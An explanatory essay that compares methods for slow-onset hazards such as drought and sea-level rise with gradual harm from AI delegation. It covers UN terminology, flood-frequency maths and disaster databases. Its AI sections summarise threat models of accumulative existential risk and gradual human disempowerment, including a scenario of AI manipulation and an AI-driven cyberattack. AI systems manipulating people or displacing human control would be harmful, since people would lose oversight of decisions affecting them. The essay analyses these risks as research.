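# Slow-onset hazards in disaster and climate assessment as a precedent for gradual harm from AI

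## Slow-onset hazards and gradual harm from AI: the background

A slow-onset hazard, such as drought, desertification or sea-level rise, does its damage gradually, over months, decades or centuries. Disaster agencies and climate scientists have spent decades working out how to recognise such hazards, measure them, trace their causes and decide when to act. Since about 2019, some researchers have described harms from artificial intelligence (AI) that would also build up gradually, as people and institutions hand more and more of their decisions to machines. These harms would come from many small changes rather than a single accident or attack. Whether methods developed for drought and sea-level rise could also work for AI is an open question.

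### The vocabulary of risk

Disaster specialists distinguish between "hazard", "risk" and "disaster", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. The standard definitions of these terms come from the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016).

Suppose rainfall in a farming district of 40,000 people stays a third below normal for three years. The *hazard* is drought, a process that may cause harm whether or not anyone lives nearby. This three-year dry spell is a *hazardous event*, an occurrence of the hazard in a particular place and time. *Exposure* refers to what is in the affected area, here the people, fields, herds and wells. *Vulnerability* covers the conditions that make them easy to harm, such as poverty or thin soil. *Capacity* is a separate term for the strengths that help people cope, such as savings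 or a well-run water board. The district has a *disaster* only when the drought interacts with all these conditions to seriously disrupt the life of the community and cause losses.

*Disaster risk* is the loss that could occur over a given period. The experts define it as a probabilistic function of the four things just named, which in symbols is

R = f(H, E, V, C)

with H for hazard, E for exposure, V for vulnerability and C for capacity. They leave the form of f open. Even so, the formula makes one thing clear: risk can rise while the hazard stays exactly the same. If the district's wells silt up, or the people who knew how to ration water move away, the next drought of equal severity will do more damage.

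In the same definitions, a slow-onset disaster is one that "emerges gradually over time". The experts set no minimum length. Their examples are drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease, while their examples of sudden-onset disasters include earthquakes and chemical explosions. *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017), the glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), uses the same wording. But the experts also note that soil degradation, deforestation and sea-level rise may be *drivers* of hazard and risk rather than hazards in themselves. A driver of risk raises exposure or vulnerability, or lowers capacity.

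That reservation matters for AI, although the UN definitions do not mention it. AI delegation, which means giving an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle, looks more like a driver of risk than a hazard such as drought. A hospital whose staff can no longer work acceptably without their software has become dependent on AI and lost capacity, and the harm comes when something else goes wrong. A slow loss of political influence would also fit the UN definition of a hazard poorly, because that definition leaves out armed conflict and other situations of social instability that humanitarian and national law already cover.

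### Two institutional traditions

Disaster risk reduction is the older and broader of the two policy traditions that deal with slow-onset hazards. Its main agreement is the UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2015), which governments negotiated in Sendai, Japan, to succeed the ten-year Hyogo Framework. The Sendai Framework applies to slow disasters as well as sudden ones. The governments observed that slow-onset disasters and small recurring ones make up a high percentage of all losses, and that they especially affect households, communities and smaller firms.

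They agreed on seven global targets. Four are to reduce deaths, the number of people affected, economic losses relative to GDP, and damage to infrastructure and basic services. The other three are to increase the number of national strategies, international support and access to early warning. For deaths and people affected, the targets compare the average rate per 100,000 people in 2020–2030 with a baseline, the average rate in 2005–2015. The indicator for deaths counts those "attributed to disasters", which is harder to do after a three-year drought than after an earthquake because somebody has to decide which deaths to attribute to the drought.

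A footnote in the Sendai text leaves climate change issues to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and there a separate tradition has grown up under the name of *loss and damage*. The phrase refers to harm from climate change that people do not, or cannot, avoid by cutting emissions or adapting. The Convention itself never defines it, as the treaty's secretariat acknowledged in a technical paper, the UNFCCC's *Slow onset events* (2012). Governments meeting at Cancun in 2010 nevertheless agreed to work on it, and named eight slow-onset events:

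- rising seas
- rising temperatures
- acidification of the oceans
- the retreat of glaciers, with its consequences
- salinization, the build-up of salt in soil and fresh water
- degradation of land and forests
- loss of biodiversity
- desertification

The UNFCCC's list of slow-onset events omits drought, although the disaster experts put it first among their own examples. The secretariat's paper treats drought as an extreme weather event with close links to gradual change. The two branches of the UN system therefore classify drought differently, and a drought that warming has made worse can fall under both. They do refer to each other. The UNFCCC's *Cancun adaptation framework* (2010) also called for better disaster risk reduction and pointed to the Hyogo Framework.

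Three years after Cancun, governments created the Warsaw International Mechanism to address loss and damage in particularly vulnerable developing countries. In the founding decision, the UNFCCC's *Warsaw international mechanism for loss and damage associated with climate change impacts* (2013), they acknowledged that loss and damage in some cases "involves more than" what adaptation can reduce. This sets the tradition apart, because it accepts from the outset that some harm will not be prevented. The mechanism's expert group on slow-onset events first met in 2021. According to the UNFCCC's *Slow Onset Events*, the group's technical work now focuses on desertification, glacial retreat and sea-level rise. *Slow Onset Events* also describes a guide the group published in February 2025, which sorts responses to rising seas into keeping the water out, living with it and moving away.

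### Risk without a culprit

Much of the early discussion of AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that somebody uses a system to do harm, for instance by faking a video. An accident means that a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division directs attention to the last link in a causal chain. Technology can also do harm by changing the situation in which people make their choices, which they called structural risk. Their example is the European railway system before World War I. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to bring on a war that few had wanted, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody had to misuse them. Historians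 still dispute how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a counterfactual test, which estimates what would have happened without the suspected cause. If replacing the malicious user or careless engineer with a better one would hardly reduce the danger, the cause lies in the structure. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

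Structure also shapes AI. In early 2018 an Uber test car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. The label "structural risk" is hard to apply strictly, since most accidents have some pressure like this behind them. A later commentary, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that the category has vague boundaries.

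Structural risk need not be slow. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own examples is a nuclear crisis that escalates because AI has made each side's missiles easier to find. Kasirzadeh (2024) made gradual build-up the centre of the argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. People usually imagine a superintelligent machine causing it in one abrupt event, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse that it can no longer survive. In her scenario, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and lost jobs have left society too weak to survive an AI-driven cyberattack that blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust blocks any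 joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total changes the climate. The 2012 UNFCCC paper describes a closer parallel, because it also involves a trigger. In Florida, once the sea had reached a critical level, a single storm surge was enough to turn upland forest and freshwater wetland into mangroves.

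The greenhouse comparison is weaker on how harms add up. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the total in the same atmosphere, but a faked video and a lost job have no common unit, and it is unclear what adding them together would mean. Kasirzadeh does not settle this. She leaves open how the feedbacks between different disruptions work, and says that models still need to be tested against history and experiment.

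### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

Kasirzadeh's scenario still ends in a sudden collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe one that needs no triggering event. People lose their influence over society even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

The argument begins with the claim that economies, cultures and states deliver, roughly and with terrible exceptions, things that people want. People secure some of these things deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people get most of them because these systems cannot run without human work and thought, and so cannot neglect people altogether.

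In most transactions, people are both the suppliers and the buyers. Farmers, shippers and baristas, for example, supply a cup of coffee mostly for their own gain, and the customer can pay for it because somebody pays for the customer's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Payment for labour makes up about 60%, a share that has held fairly steady for more than a century.

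States need people too. They depend on taxes, recruit soldiers and police from the population, and rely on officials who can refuse an order. Even a dictator has to worry about a coup. Culture is tied to people more loosely. A custom or belief lasts only as long as people keep it up, so one that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete across nearly all mental work, which would leave few other tasks to move to and could remove the need for human workers. This could happen without anyone planning it, because firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't, and governments that hold back fear falling behind their rivals. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, they also have less reason to learn it, which makes the machines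 harder to do without.

The consequences differ from one system to the next. Without wages, households lose their bargaining power as workers and their influence as customers. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content, and an automated police force has no officers who might refuse to fire. AI systems that produce and spread ideas among themselves could sustain a belief system that harms its human followers. Where markets or governments already reward harmful conduct, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

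The best evidence for this step comes from rentier states, which live on outside revenue such as oil more than on taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as states that can act more independently of their citizens because they depend less on them. This evidence is only suggestive, because oil states still need human soldiers and clerks and so can show at most a mild form of the effect. The claim that being needed for their labour protects people more than votes and laws do is harder still to check. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the importance of this need is hard to see because nobody has seen it absent. If votes, courts and property rights could keep firms and governments serving people's interests even if human labour were no longer needed, the argument would lose most of its force.

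The state might tax AI companies and support the people they displace, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that using one system to check the others would be enough, because nothing ensures that power passing between systems will serve human interests. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also create one in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays every household an income, households have enough to live on, but they depend more on the state, which gains economic leverage over them and needs them less because they no longer fund it. There is also little reason to expect one system to keep serving human interests while the others stop doing so, because the incentives to adopt AI act on all of them.

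Gradual harm from AI could look like prosperity for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, and perhaps grow richer, but have less and less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Wages in the paper's simplified model rise as automation advances and then collapse before it is complete, so anyone tracking only wages would see improvement until quite late.

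### How much people delegate, and what they gain

All this assumes that people are handing their decisions over to AI, and as of June 2026 nobody knew on what scale. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" strictly, to mean letting an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. For example, a person who asks a chatbot what a contract clause means is not necessarily delegating, but may be if they sign the contract on the strength of its answer.

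By that standard the evidence is thin. More people now consult AI about their health, legal problems, money and private troubles, and young people seem more willing than others to turn to it for guidance. But most studies record what people intend or report, and few observe what they decide. Words typical of language models have also become more common in academic writing and podcasts, which suggests that AI influences how people talk but doesn't show who is making their decisions.

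People have good reasons to delegate to AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can reach those who cannot find or afford a professional, improve decisions that would otherwise be poor, and bring up options the user would not have considered. Any harm may be visible only across many users. In controlled studies that they cite, generative AI could raise the quality or novelty of one person's work while making different people's work more alike. Similarly, a driver gets the benefit of using a car while everybody shares the exhaust. A survey of satisfied users would not detect the harm in either case.

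### Three conditions for moving a method

Methods for slow-onset hazards rely on many assumptions, which sea-level rise, one of the best-understood cases, illustrates. The conditions below come from asking what these methods would lack if applied to delegation. None of the works on AI above sets them out as a test.

Tracking a slow-onset hazard requires a variable that people have measured consistently over time. According to the UNFCCC paper, global sea level rose by about 1.7 mm a year between 1950 and 2009, and satellite measurements show a rise of about 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2009. Both figures measure the same quantity, although the instruments changed. A few long data series are relevant to AI, including the labour share of GDP, but that share can change for many other reasons. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct indicators, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions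 that AI systems make, but these are still proposals and have no historical data.

Assessing gradual harm also requires a baseline or, better, a counterfactual in which the driver is absent. A baseline like the one in the Sendai targets can show that something has changed, but only a counterfactual can show how much of the change would have happened anyway. Establishing either is unusually difficult for AI. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many social systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt that a human population untouched by AI still exists to sample, since models may shape what people do before anyone records it as human behaviour. Older records help only where they happen to include the relevant measurements.

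Finally, researchers need a tested account of how the driver causes the harm. Warming expands seawater and melts ice, the higher sea pushes salt into soils and aquifers, and harvests shrink. Researchers can check each of these links separately. The links from delegation to disempowerment are plausible, and evidence from oil states gives some support to one of them, the dependence of states on taxpayers, but nobody has tested the whole chain.

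Methods differ in how much evidence they require. A government can pay farmers whenever a rainfall index falls below an agreed figure without knowing why the rain failed, provided the index follows the farmers' losses closely enough. An investigator would need measurements, a comparison case and a mechanism to show that delegation to AI caused a particular loss.

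## Where slow-onset hazards differ from sudden ones

The UN's disaster experts set no minimum length for a slow-onset disaster, and the UN climate regime has no official definition of slow onset. In *Slow-onset Processes and Resulting Loss and Damage*, Schäfer, Jorks and colleagues (2021) compared reports published since 2007 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. They found 13 different terms for slow onset, none of them defined.

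Their own definition contrasts slow-onset processes with sudden events, which are single and discrete, last hours or days, and have a beginning or end that people can identify. A slow-onset process takes years or longer and has no clear start or end. They therefore avoid the UN's phrase "slow-onset event", because an event is something people can date. Stabinsky and Hoffmaister (2012) had already objected to that phrase in *Loss and damage*, a briefing for climate negotiators.

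Slow and sudden hazards also differ in what people can foresee. Nobody can predict in which year a cyclone will hit a given port, or how hard. It is easy to foresee that the sea will keep rising, but the effect on a particular port depends on local conditions, such as how much groundwater the town pumps from beneath it.

In the 2012 UNFCCC paper, slow onset can result from gradual change over many years or from recurring events that become more frequent or more intense. By that definition, a coast that floods more often each decade has a slow-onset problem, even though each flood is sudden.

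### Hardly worse than yesterday

In 1994, the political scientist Michael Glantz described what he called creeping environmental problems. Such a problem is only slightly worse today than it was yesterday, and it will probably worsen about as little tomorrow. On any given day, people have no particular reason to change their behavior, but the changes add up until someone decides they amount to a crisis.

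Glantz returned to the idea in *Creeping environmental problems in the Aral Sea basin*. From the early 1960s, Soviet leaders diverted the two rivers that feed the Aral Sea, in Central Asia, to irrigate cotton. Over the following decades the water level fell by about 15 metres and the sea lost half its surface area. Satellite images had shown the decline since at least the mid-1970s, but the Soviet Union did not confirm it until the mid-1980s.

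Glantz divides the response to a creeping problem into thresholds. People notice a change, come to see it as a problem, then as a crisis, accept that somebody must act, and finally act. They often disagree about which threshold they have reached. There may also be physical thresholds, beyond which the damage is hard to reverse, but Glantz thinks people can often identify these only afterwards. Climate scientists, for example, adopted a doubling of carbon dioxide as a benchmark, although nothing in particular happens at that level.

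Measurements do not quickly end the disagreement. Estimates of how fast desert was spreading in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, differed by a factor of ten, and some researchers came to doubt that it was spreading at all. People who wanted to delay action could cite the scientific literature to justify waiting. Glantz's account describes this delay well, but it does not predict how long it will last.

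### Whether slow disasters are disasters

Some disaster researchers wanted to keep slow-onset hazards out of their field. In 1998 E. L. Quarantelli, a pioneer of the sociology of disasters, proposed to exclude famines, epidemics and droughts and treat them as social problems. He argued that they lack the disruption, concentrated in time and place, that people associate with disasters, and that many well-established findings about behavior in disasters do not seem to apply to these events.

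The point about disruption is weak because the disasters researchers already study vary enormously in how concentrated they are. The point about findings is better, and it applies equally to anyone who wants to use methods from disaster research on AI. But Quarantelli admitted that he was relying on informal and unsystematic observations. COVID-19 later made the exclusion harder to defend. In *Not All Disasters Are Disasters*, Savitt and Montano observe that the pandemic did not fit neatly into the existing understanding of disasters, which created difficulties for research, practice and policy. Governments still had to manage the emergency, even if Quarantelli's supporters could take the poor fit as confirmation of his view.

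Ten years before Quarantelli's proposal, Lewis had rejected the distinction, arguing that all disasters are slow in onset once one considers what made the local people susceptible. An earthquake may last a minute, but the badly built flats that make a city susceptible to it can accumulate over decades. If Lewis is right, Quarantelli was excluding famine for a feature that every disaster shares.

Lewis is surely right about vulnerability, but speed still matters to the people affected. In a famine, unlike an earthquake, households have to decide what to give up without knowing whether the worst is over. They often go hungry to keep their animals and seed, because eating the herd now could leave them poor for years.

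Staupe-Delgado (2019), in *Progress, traditions and future directions in research on disasters involving slow-onset hazards*, reviewed the literature and found that most publications that mention slow-onset hazards do so only to set them aside. Staupe-Delgado's work on creeping disasters treats speed as a matter of degree and groups the difficulties under four themes:

- **The concept of disaster.** Many definitions describe something sudden. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, for instance, has defined a disaster as a "sudden, calamitous event".
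- **Measurement.** Somebody has to choose the point at which bad conditions become a disaster, and many indicators, such as child malnutrition, rise only once the harm is under way.
- **Early warning and response.** A slow hazard leaves more time to act, yet help often comes late, as it did in Somalia in 2011. A politician who acts early pays the cost immediately, and voters seldom reward anyone for a disaster that did not happen.
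- **Management and termination.** Some governments and agencies cannot legally release money until somebody declares an emergency. Staupe-Delgado (2019), in *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*, adds that slow disasters often fall outside the mandates of disaster agencies altogether.

### Drought, famine and the sea

Drought is hard to classify as either slow-onset or sudden. Some IPCC reports list it among slow-onset hazards, while Schäfer and colleagues exclude it because they regard it as extreme weather that lasts for a season or so. Stabinsky and Hoffmaister suggest that drought is hard to classify because the word implies that wetter conditions will return. Models they cite project that by 2100 southern Mexico will usually be as dry as it now is in an extreme drought, and by then the region will simply be arid. Drought is a departure from the baseline,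 whereas aridity is a change in the baseline. Both can develop slowly, so speed alone does not distinguish them.

In the UN sense, famine is a disaster rather than a hazard. It can occur without a drought. Long floods preceded the Bangladesh famine of 1974, which killed at least 300,000 people, and recent famines have had more to do with war and destitution than with the weather.

UN agencies and aid organisations nevertheless declare a famine much as if it were an event. In the area concerned, more than 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of children must be acutely malnourished, and more than two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day. Critics object that a crisis that kills 4,000 people in three months can count as a famine under these thresholds when one that kills 100,000 over a year does not.

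Sea-level rise is a much clearer case of a slow hazard, but people on many coasts experience it mostly through sudden floods.

### How a slow rise enters a model of sudden events

An event-based risk model lists possible events and gives each one a frequency λ, the expected number per year, and a consequence c. The expected annual loss is the sum of their products:

expected annual loss = Σ λᵢcᵢ

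In the simplest version of the model, these numbers stay fixed. A slow change makes one of them drift, and for floods the size of the effect is easy to derive.

Suppose that the highest water level of each year follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice for yearly maxima. The probability that the water stays below a level z all year is

F(z) = exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/s))

Here μ sets where the distribution lies, and the scale s sets how much the maxima vary from year to year. If floods occur independently of one another, the probability of a year without any flood above z is also exp(−N), where N is the expected number of such floods per year. Setting the two expressions equal gives

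N(z) = exp(−(z − μ)/s)

Now let the average sea level rise by h while the storms stay the same. Every water level goes up by h, so μ becomes μ + h, and the new frequency is

N′(z) = exp(−(z − μ − h)/s) = exp(h/s) × N(z)

With s = 0.1 m and h = 0.2 m, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4. A 100-year flood, one with a 1% chance in any given year, now comes about every 14 years. If each such flood costs a town $50 million, its expected annual loss rises from $0.5 million to $3.7 million. Another 20 cm would bring the flood about every two years.

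At the rate satellites measured between 1993 and 2009, sea level would take about 60 years to rise the first 20 cm. Floods would become only about 3% more frequent each year, which is too small a change to notice from one year to the next and fits what Glantz calls a creeping problem.

The same rise in sea level increases flood frequency more on a coast where water levels vary little. If s is 0.05 m, a 20 cm rise makes floods 55 times as frequent, but if s is 0.2 m, it makes them only 2.7 times as frequent.

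The formula is a simplification because z drops out of the multiplier, so 10-year and 500-year floods become more frequent by the same factor. On real coasts, the factor varies with the severity of the flood. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study of the United States in which moderate floods increase more strongly in places such as Charleston and New York, while rare, extreme floods increase faster in places such as Seattle. The study projected that, on average across its sites, today's 100-year floods would be 25 times as frequent by 2050 in a moderate scenario. The formula gives the same factor when the rise is about 3.2 times s.

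### Harm without an event

A gradual change in how often events occur does not account for land permanently lost to the sea or for salt in the groundwater. A family whose well has turned salty is worse off every day, though there may be no flood to count. Stabinsky and Hoffmaister complained that the Cancun list leaves out *state shifts*, which are qualitative and often irreversible changes in the condition of a system. They counted social changes among these, such as the point at which a fishery no longer provides enough fish for the community that depends on it.

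One way to include such harm is to add a term to the model:

annual loss = Σ λᵢ(t)cᵢ(t) + D(x(t))

Here t is time, x is the state of the system, such as the area of dry land, and D is the yearly loss from being in that state. A modeller could leave out D by treating the loss of a field as an event with a date. That may work for a single field, but for a loss that builds up over decades, it assigns all the harm to one rather arbitrary day, much as a famine declaration does.

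### Lost skills and lost influence

Both parts of this formula have a counterpart in AI, although none of the works on AI discussed so far presents it this way. In an invented example, a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to treat first. The system fails twice a year, and each time the staff have to sort 100 patients themselves. At first they make serious mistakes with five of them. Ten years later, when few of the staff have ever done the job unaided, they make serious mistakes with 20. The expected number of serious mistakes during outages has risen from 10 to 40 a year, although the software fails no more often. The calculation is the same as for floods, except that the consequence c drifts instead of the frequency λ.

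Flood engineers have an advantage here, because tide gauges record the height of the sea whether or not there is a flood. The hospital may not discover how far its staff's skills have declined until the system fails, and the more reliable the system, the longer that will take. A drill with the software switched off would reveal the decline sooner. There is also no known equivalent of exp(h/s) for how fast mistakes multiply as people lose practice.

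Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario fits the event-based part of the formula because the earlier disruptions increase the damage from the final cyberattack. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario fits badly because it needs no triggering event, so the loss of influence it describes could only go into D.

If influence matters only because it protects people from bad decisions, as a sceptic might argue, then losing it is a loss of capacity, and the event-based part could represent that loss as bad decisions becoming more frequent or more damaging. But if having a say is valuable in itself, people who lose it have lost something even in a year when every decision turns out well. Anyone who relies on an event-based model alone therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that influence has no value beyond protecting people from bad decisions.

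### Objections to treating AI as a slow hazard

The sea takes decades to rise by the width of a hand, but AI may change society within years. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi accepts the argument of Kulveit and colleagues but points out that "gradual" is relative to a sudden takeover. One reader of their paper suggested a timeline of five to ten years, and thezvi thinks the point of no return could come sooner.

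Glantz's creeping problems cover a wide range of speeds. Global warming takes decades to centuries, while droughts and famines develop over several months to a few years. In all of them, each day's change is small. The daily change can also be small in a process that takes five years, so the label can apply there too, but not every method will work. A technique that needs 30 years of records can't be used on a process that lasts seven.

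AI delegation can also be called a hazard even though people choose it, often for good reasons. The Aral Sea shrank because Soviet leaders chose to divert its rivers to grow cotton. Glantz notes that people may at first see a creeping change as a step towards a better life, and at that stage they may be right. A large number of shrimp ponds will destroy a mangrove forest, even though a single pond does not. UNDRR counts economic gains as part of a disaster's impact, so the disaster vocabulary does not assume that all effects are bad.

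The Aral Sea's decline and delegation to AI still differ in who bears the harm. The decision-makers in Moscow did not suffer from the sea's shrinking, and Glantz calls such people "risk makers" because they create risks for others. Someone who delegates to AI may both enjoy the benefit and lose the skill, and could in principle stop. Competition may prevent a firm in a tight market from stopping, but it does not prevent a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash from doing so.

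Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out social mechanisms. Kulveit and colleagues do rely on competition as a mechanism throughout, but Jedlička objects that every feedback in these scenarios speeds up the decline, whereas real societies push back. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811–1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, creative workers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

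Jedlička thinks the skilled workers AI now threatens may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. People who depend on the AI industry for their living could come into conflict with those it has displaced, and the outcome could differ between the United States, Europe and China. The expectation of superhuman AI might cause an upheaval large enough to redirect AI development before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

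Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken once the economy and the state no longer need people's work. Luddite resistance does not refute this, because employers in 1811 still needed workers, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. His critique is stronger for the early years, because if the change is gradual, people should have a period when they can see what they are losing and still have the power to resist.

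Climate scientists deal with a similar uncertainty by making their projections conditional. The IPCC's 2019 projections for sea-level rise by 2100 ranged from 0.43 m with low emissions to 0.84 m with high emissions. The higher figure assumed high emissions without predicting that governments would do nothing. Gradual disempowerment could likewise be read as what would happen if resistance stayed weak, though how likely that is remains unknown. Jedlička has not turned these mechanisms into a systematic way to build scenarios, and accepts that unrest could suddenly interrupt the gradual path after a long time.

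## Recording a slow process in a database of events

An event-based risk model needs frequencies and consequences. For disasters, these usually come from a database with one row per event, listing its date, place and losses. An earthquake fits this format easily. Before a drought can be entered, somebody has to decide when it began, when it ended and how far it reached, and different decisions can produce very different statistics from the same dry years.

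### How a drought becomes a row

The most widely used free database of this kind is EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database. The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED), in Belgium, has run it since 1988, and it lists more than 26,000 disasters going back to 1900. A disaster qualifies if it meets any one of these criteria:

- at least ten people dead or missing
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless
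- a declaration of emergency or a call for international assistance

CRED publishes an entry only after two sources confirm that it qualifies, according to EM-DAT's *Protocols*. If the sources disagree about the losses, the database manager chooses a figure case by case. CRED also converts vague reports into exact numbers, recording "thousands affected" as 2,000.

Droughts can be included in EM-DAT because none of its criteria concerns how quickly a disaster develops. But each one is still recorded as an event and must have a start year, although staff may leave the month and day blank. EM-DAT's *General Issues* acknowledges that the agencies that report disasters share no protocol for when one begins or ends, and CRED does not try to correct for the differences between agencies.

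The number of recent droughts in East Africa depends on how they are counted. ICPAC's *East Africa Drought Disaster Events* (2025), a short list from the region's climate centre, matches each country's drought with its EM-DAT number. Ten of the countries had droughts between 2019 and 2023. Ethiopia has two numbers, Kenya and Somalia share one, and South Sudan, Sudan and Uganda have one each. The list shows no EM-DAT entry for Burundi, Djibouti, Eritrea or Tanzania, even though the drought in Burundi left 1.4 million people short of food. One could count ten droughts by country, seven by row or six by EM-DAT number, and a meteorologist who saw a single regional drought would count one.

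Deaths are even harder to record. According to a chapter on PreventionWeb, a website run by UNDRR, EM-DAT held only 4,472 drought deaths worldwide from 1990 to 2009. ICPAC cites an estimate of 43,000 excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal times) for Somalia in 2022 alone. Drought seldom kills directly. People die of hunger and disease, often during a war, and whoever records the death may not mention the drought. According to EM-DAT's own documentation, the database fails to capture drought mortality for this reason.

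CRED has also reclassified most famines in its database as droughts, with "famine" as a secondary label, because it now classifies disasters by the hazard that triggered them. In September 2023 it removed 14 "complex disasters", which were major famines not caused mainly by drought. As a result, famines caused mainly by war no longer have their own category.

### The review of 2007

For many years, CRED's drought entries were inconsistent with one another. *Documenting drought-related disasters* (Below, Grover-Kopec and Dilley, 2007) reviewed all 807 drought entries and 76 famine entries from 1900 to 2004. Start and end dates followed no common rule, some losses were recorded under the wrong disaster, and droughts that lasted several years or crossed borders were especially difficult to record. The three researchers developed a standard method for describing droughts, consistent with how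 the database treated other natural hazards, and applied it to the whole record.

The number of drought entries fell by 56%, to about 355. Recorded deaths rose by 20% and economic losses by 35%. Average deaths per entry therefore rose to about 2.7 times their previous level (1.20 ÷ 0.44) and average losses to about 3.1 times (1.35 ÷ 0.44), although the droughts themselves had not changed. Part of the rise in deaths probably came from the reclassified famines.

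In the risk model, the frequency λ fell by more than half and the consequence c nearly tripled, so their product, the expected number of deaths a year, changed by only a fifth. Arbitrary divisions between droughts are therefore acceptable for estimating the average yearly toll, provided no death is counted twice, but they matter a great deal for judging whether droughts are becoming more common.

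After the revision, drought accounted for more than half of all recorded deaths from natural hazards. Since there were 4,472 drought deaths for 1990–2009, almost all the recorded drought deaths must have occurred before 1990. Governments and aid agencies may have become much better at keeping people alive through droughts, or record-keepers may have become worse at linking deaths to drought. The database alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

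### Trends made by better reporting

The number of disasters recorded in EM-DAT each year climbs steeply from the 1960s, but the rise can't simply be read as the effect of climate change. Disasters became easier to learn about after the US government opened an office for foreign disasters in 1964, CRED began work in 1973, and the World Wide Web arrived in the 1990s. In *EM-DAT*, the database team's account of its methods, Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues cite recent studies that attribute the rise between the 1960s and the 2000s largely to better reporting of disasters with few deaths.

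If N disasters occur in a year and a fraction p of them reach the database, it contains pN disasters for that year. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the count triples even if N stays the same. CRED strongly advises users to exclude data from before 2000 when looking for trends. Delforge and colleagues add that excluding disasters with few deaths also makes a trend more reliable, because the deadliest disasters are more likely to have been recorded throughout.

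Another bias relevant to slow hazards is that the entry criteria exclude small disasters, whose combined harm may be large. Fifty floods that each killed five people and affected 80 would cause 250 deaths without producing one entry, unless somebody declared an emergency. PreventionWeb's *Disaster losses and statistics* cites an analysis of 104 countries in which small and medium disasters caused 68% of economic losses between 2005 and 2017.

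Some kinds of loss also go unrecorded. Only about a fifth of EM-DAT entries include a figure for economic damage, and insured property is covered better than anything else. Coverage also varies by country, with nine countries, including Japan, India and France, accounting for roughly half of all the heatwaves in the database. Heatwave deaths usually have to be estimated as excess deaths, which is difficult in a country that does not register deaths.

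When analysts added slow-onset disasters to estimates for Asia and the Pacific, the expected annual loss more than quadrupled, to $675 billion, according to PreventionWeb. That figure is modelled, so it depends on how the analysts chose to value a drought, but it suggests that estimates that leave out slow hazards can miss much of the loss.

### One entry for every year

The UN has been trying to replace these improvised habits with rules. *The Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework* (2026), by the Inter-Agency Expert Group on Disaster-related Statistics, is a draft for the UN Statistical Commission's March 2026 session. The draft assigns a sudden event to the year in which it starts. Under the draft, statisticians should record a slow event that lasts several years, such as a drought from 2021 to 2023, once for each year it persists, along with its impacts, and note in the metadata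 that the entries belong together.

This lets compilers record a drought before it ends and list the losses in the years when people suffered them. It also lets them record desertification, which may never end.

The cost is that the yearly count no longer measures how often slow events begin. Suppose that droughts start at an average rate of λ per year, at any time of year, and last D years. Each one then touches D + 1 calendar years on average, and the expected number of entries per year is

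entries per year = λ(D + 1)

Suppose a new drought begins every four years on average, lasts two years, and is counted in every calendar year it touches. A two-year drought that starts partway through a year touches three calendar years, so the average count is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 per year. If droughts lengthen to three years, the count rises by a third, to 0.25 × 4 = 1, although droughts begin no more often than before. The number of drought years may well be more useful to a farmer, but a risk model should not use it as the frequency of new droughts.

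The draft includes a column that corrects for counting the same event in several regions, but not in several years. A disaster in three regions counts once in each, and an adjustment of −2 brings the national total back to one. Anyone who adds the national totals for 2021, 2022 and 2023, however, will count the three-year drought three times, unless they follow the metadata or each event has a permanent identifier. Joining such a series to an older one with a single entry per drought would also produce a jump in recorded droughts in the year of the changeover.

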